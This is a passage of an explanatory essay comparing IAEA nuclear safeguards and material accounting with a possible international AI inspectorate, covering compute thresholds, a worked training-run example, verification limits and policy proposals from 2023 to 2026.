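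The state then declares what it has. It must tell the agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and describe the layout and the expected flow of material before any arrives. Operators keep accounts of their stocks, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count and measure on site. The basic sum for any period is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

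If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain the gap, but someone could also be removing amounts small enough to pass as error, so the agency has to track how the differences add up over time.

To decide how large a gap matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb components. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. These times help the agency decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a loss.

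Even these figures are disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. On that view, 1 kg of missing plutonium would be alarming. But the agency and its critics agree that the thresholds should be set in kilograms of these materials.

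Inspectors also have to allow for deception. An operator might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors guard against this with seals, cameras, samples and, in some states, random visits at short notice. Hidden sites are harder to deal with. In the 1990s, after discovering undeclared material in states that had accepted full safeguards, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives it more information and access to more places. With this kind of access, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020, according to the IAEA.

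If a state's nuclear accounts fail verification, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. But the agency loses much of its knowledge when it loses access. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the agency asked Iran for new design information for the damaged facilities and a special report on its enriched uranium (IAEA 2025). In February 2026 the agency stopped all field verification in Iran because of the military conflict, and by June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA 2026).

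### What the inspectors cost

The IAEA planned a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Its members agreed to no increase, even to cover inflation. *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) lists 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025 and 199 vacant posts, some of them unfilled because of the budget. The IAEA reports that it employs about 2,560 people, including support staff, and that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

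IAEA members do not always pay on time. The EU expressed strong concern that €124.2 million in contributions was outstanding, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025.

Britain could have afforded to start a similar inspectorate for AI. The £100 million it gave its AI taskforce in April 2023 was well over half of what the IAEA now plans to spend on verification in a year, and an AI inspectorate would have begun with a handful of companies. Recruiting experts would have been harder than finding the money, because the companies being inspected would have been competing for the same people.

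### What an AI authority could have counted

A London authority could have asked states to declare chips, training runs or models, and each would have shown inspectors something different.

| What states declare | What an inspector could check | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, numbers installed, electricity use | What the chips computed; chips bought through intermediaries |
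| Training runs | Dates, number of chips used, the developer's logs | Runs kept just below the threshold; later changes to the model |
| Models | Test results for the version supplied | Other copies and versions; abilities that the tests miss |

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs thousands of them at one site or a few. But chips are tools with many ordinary uses, more like the equipment in a uranium plant than the uranium, so an inspector who knew where every chip was would still have to find out what it was being used for.

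Models are closer to what people fear, but nuclear accounting does not work on them. It detects theft by looking for missing material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a summary of a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, identifies copying as one of the main differences between the two technologies.

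Training runs are probably the best compromise for inspection, and OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 suggested a similar approach. A large run takes months and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have a chance to act before there is a finished model to copy.

### A worked example: one large training run

Suppose a 2023 agreement had required states to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer in California uses 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for the best chips of that year. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run crosses the threshold after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

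If the authority worked like the IAEA, the developer would report the run to the US government, which would send a declaration to London. The owner of the data centre, often another company, would report separately so that the authority could compare the two accounts. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips, check the electricity bills and read the logs.

Inspectors could also draw up accounts of computing use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of verification methods, covers "compute accounting" and the difficulty of doing it when operations are repeated. In a simple version, inspectors compare the computing the developer has declared with what the chips could have done. If the chips were running for 150 days and the developer declared 116 days of training, the other 34 days are unaccounted for, which is enough time for roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a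 third of the threshold. The developer might blame repairs, failed experiments or repeated work, and the inspectors would have to decide whether to believe it, much as nuclear inspectors do with the missing kilogram of plutonium.

A threshold based on the amount of computing would miss a lot. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, report nothing and have a model almost as capable as one that crossed the threshold. It could also divide the work into stages and claim that each was a separate project. Better training methods would let a rival reach the same ability with less computing, so the authority would need to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more companies. The plutonium threshold needs no such revision because the amount required for a bomb does not fall every year.

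AI inspectors who arrived late would also find less evidence than nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors in Iran could still find uranium particles, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of a job once it has started another. The developer would hold the records and could alter them to deceive the authority.

An inspectorate of this kind could still have been useful for telling governments that a very large training run was under way, which in June 2023 they could learn only if the company chose to tell them. But it could not have tracked the model afterwards or determined from the number of operations whether the model was dangerous.

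### Who would judge the danger, and whose laboratories

Nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check independently against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, for which no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. If an inspector in 2023 had shown that a model gave alarming answers about a virus, the company could have replied that the same facts were in a library, and the two sides would have had no agreed scale for settling the argument.

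The authority would also have had to inspect different kinds of countries. The IAEA does its most thorough work in states without nuclear weapons, but the important frontier AI laboratories were in the United States, China and Britain, whose nuclear industries are under lighter "voluntary offer" agreements. If the AI authority had copied the nuclear system's exemptions, it would not have inspected the countries with the most advanced models. To inspect them, it would have had to ask for more than they had ever given the IAEA.

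Commercial secrets are another, smaller difficulty. Private companies with strong commercial motives lead in AI, whereas governments designed and built nuclear weapons. But the IAEA also inspects company-run plants, and its staff must protect industrial secrets. An AI company's most valuable secret is the model itself, which a careless or dishonest inspector could carry away on a disk. Inspectors could reduce this risk by working only on the company's premises.

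### Almost four years against five months

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN in December 1953, and the agency came into existence in July 1957. It carried out its first field inspection only in 1962, and the first comprehensive agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty date from 1972. The additional protocol, which gave inspectors a better chance of finding hidden sites, followed in 1997.

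Britain announced its summit on 7 June 2023 and held it at Bletchley less than five months later. The summit did not produce an inspection treaty, and no government could have negotiated one in that time. But the comparison with nuclear inspection does not explain why Britain never proposed one. Eisenhower's speech presented an idea without a treaty, and Sunak could have used the summit to open negotiations in the same way.

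A definition that diplomats agreed on in 2023 could have been out of date before enough parliaments ratified it. A treaty could have avoided this problem by leaving the threshold to a technical committee, but only if governments trusted the committee.

### Britain had no inspection regime of its own

The IAEA depends on each state having a national authority that collects records from operators and helps inspectors gain access. It also trains countries to run these authorities, and in 2024 it began a new round of help for Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana.

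No British law in 2023 obliged an AI developer to report a training run, keep records of its computing or submit a model for safety testing. If Britain had joined such an authority, it could not have made a reliable declaration about Google DeepMind, which is based in London, without the company's help. AISI later tested models by voluntary arrangement, which gave it experience but no legal powers that another country could copy.

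This was the obstacle most within the government's control. Britain could have passed a short law, without French or Chinese consent, requiring companies working there to report large training runs. The law would have covered only a small part of the industry, but Britain could have pointed to it as an example when asking other countries to accept inspectors.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions and lists domestic regulation first. Building them in that order makes sense because international inspectors can check a national regulator's records much more easily than they can create records where none exist.

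### Researchers on whether it could work

Some of this analysis was available before The Times published its story. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, published in April 2023, found significant similarities between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI agreements. In both, inspectors would have to cover governments and companies, protect sensitive information and check national inventories of items with civilian and military uses. The main difference was political, in that states would probably be less willing to accept costly checks on AI because AI security was a fairly low priority for them, although that might change as the risks became more pressing.

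In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* described four possible bodies. One was a commission to build scientific consensus, whose main difficulties would be politicisation and the science itself. Britain's scientific report resembles this commission. Another was a joint safety research project, which would need access to models and might draw talented people away from other work. AISI does some of this project's work and also depends on access to models. A third body would spread access to the technology.

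The proposal closest to an IAEA was the "Advanced AI Governance Agency", which would have had to persuade states to join, keep up with changing risks and stop its remit from growing too wide. Britain instead chose bodies that could start work without first having to win states over.

Several researchers think an inspectorate is feasible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place, and that strong verification is possible if governments want it enough. This is persuasive for large training runs, as the example of the 25,000 chips suggests, but less so for copied models, because an inspector cannot see copies that have already left the data centre.

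The 2025 proposal for four institutions responds to three common criticisms of an IAEA for AI. One is that experts disagree about the risks. The proposal argues that independent tests can supply evidence about particular models, such as whether they help with cyberattacks. Britain has done the most to make that answer credible, since testing is AISI's main work. Another criticism is that AI is intangible software. The proposal responds that the finished model may be intangible, but developing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. This argument holds as long as dangerous abilities require the largest data centres.

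The IAEA's own record is mixed, though the remaining criticism is that it has failed. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both full safeguards and the additional protocol. For almost all the others, it could confirm this only for declared material and was still looking for anything undeclared. An AI authority with similar results would be well worth having, though it would often have to admit uncertainty.

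Other scholars doubt that governments should copy a single agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the literature and finds considerable scrutiny of the IAEA idea. AI governance may instead develop as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge, and several authors would combine parts of the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and the aviation agency. Governance since Bletchley has developed much like this, with national institutes, a network that links them and two scientific reports. But neither the institutes nor the network can require an inspection, and creating more such bodies would not change that.

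*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the industry could capture its inspectors and that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI. It also describes the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Britain would have struggled to offer a similar bargain in 2023 because American companies owned most of the models that other countries might have wanted in exchange for letting inspectors in.

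### Do the calls of 2026 solve these problems?

Politicians and campaigners have made more such calls in 2026, after AI systems caused security incidents. In September, a candidate to lead the UN wanted governments to regulate AI much as they do nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the countries that host AI companies or supply the industry to agree on common red lines, with independent verification of AI systems, according to HotNews.ro's *„Un risc existențial pentru omenire”*. Including the supplier countries is sensible because they can help trace the chips.

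In July, Accascina (2026) made the proposal closest to an inspectorate, in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*. He notes that the UN is present where people use AI but not where companies build it, and cites the IAEA as proof that the UN can do technical work at the source. Britain and the United States already test models before release, and he asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. This is a strong argument for sharing test results more widely.

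On the problem of access, Accascina argues that companies gain from outside evaluation because it gives them a credential they can cite. Many do, but the incentive is weakest for a company with something to hide, and it doesn't overcome a government's objections. In September, for example, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI. That trouble lasted 17 days, and a UN inspectorate without legal powers would have had the same trouble, probably for longer.

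In June, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, called for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. A ban might be simpler to agree on than detailed rules, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to show that nobody anywhere was doing the forbidden work, which is the kind of conclusion the IAEA finds hardest to reach. They would also need a definition of superintelligence they could apply before anyone had built it.

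Some people with experience of nuclear diplomacy are sceptical. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. His objection may not apply to an authority that inspected only the largest training runs, which would fall far short of global control. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

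The most useful change since 2023 is that governments now have teams that can test models and a growing literature on how to check training runs, so inspectors would start with better tools than Britain could have given them at Bletchley. The incidents have also made the danger less hypothetical, but according to the analysis that Digi24 summarised, they will probably not sustain enough political pressure for lasting oversight, because most people have not felt any harm from them. The calls do not solve the problem of copied models, and they still depend on the consent of the countries where the companies are based.

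### Which of these obstacles ministers considered

Sunak and his advisers cited some of these difficulties: governments' poor understanding of the models, the slowness of UN processes and the lack of security cooperation with China. AISI's founding paper also suggested research into ways of verifying compliance, so officials knew by November that reliable methods were missing.

But these explanations date from the autumn, and most concerned domestic rules, testing or the shape of the summit. None was a stated reason for rejecting an international inspectorate. The officials who dismissed a new organisation in May called it unrealistic, and the Guardian did not report them mentioning verification.

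The more technical objections come only from researchers. No minister or official is known to have discussed in 2023 how to account for computing power, what to do about copied models, or why states that resist nuclear inspectors would accept AI inspectors. Civil servants may have raised these problems in private, and could have consulted Britain's many experts on nuclear safeguards. But officials usually encounter such problems when they start to draft an inspection treaty, and no evidence has emerged that anyone in London had begun drafting one.
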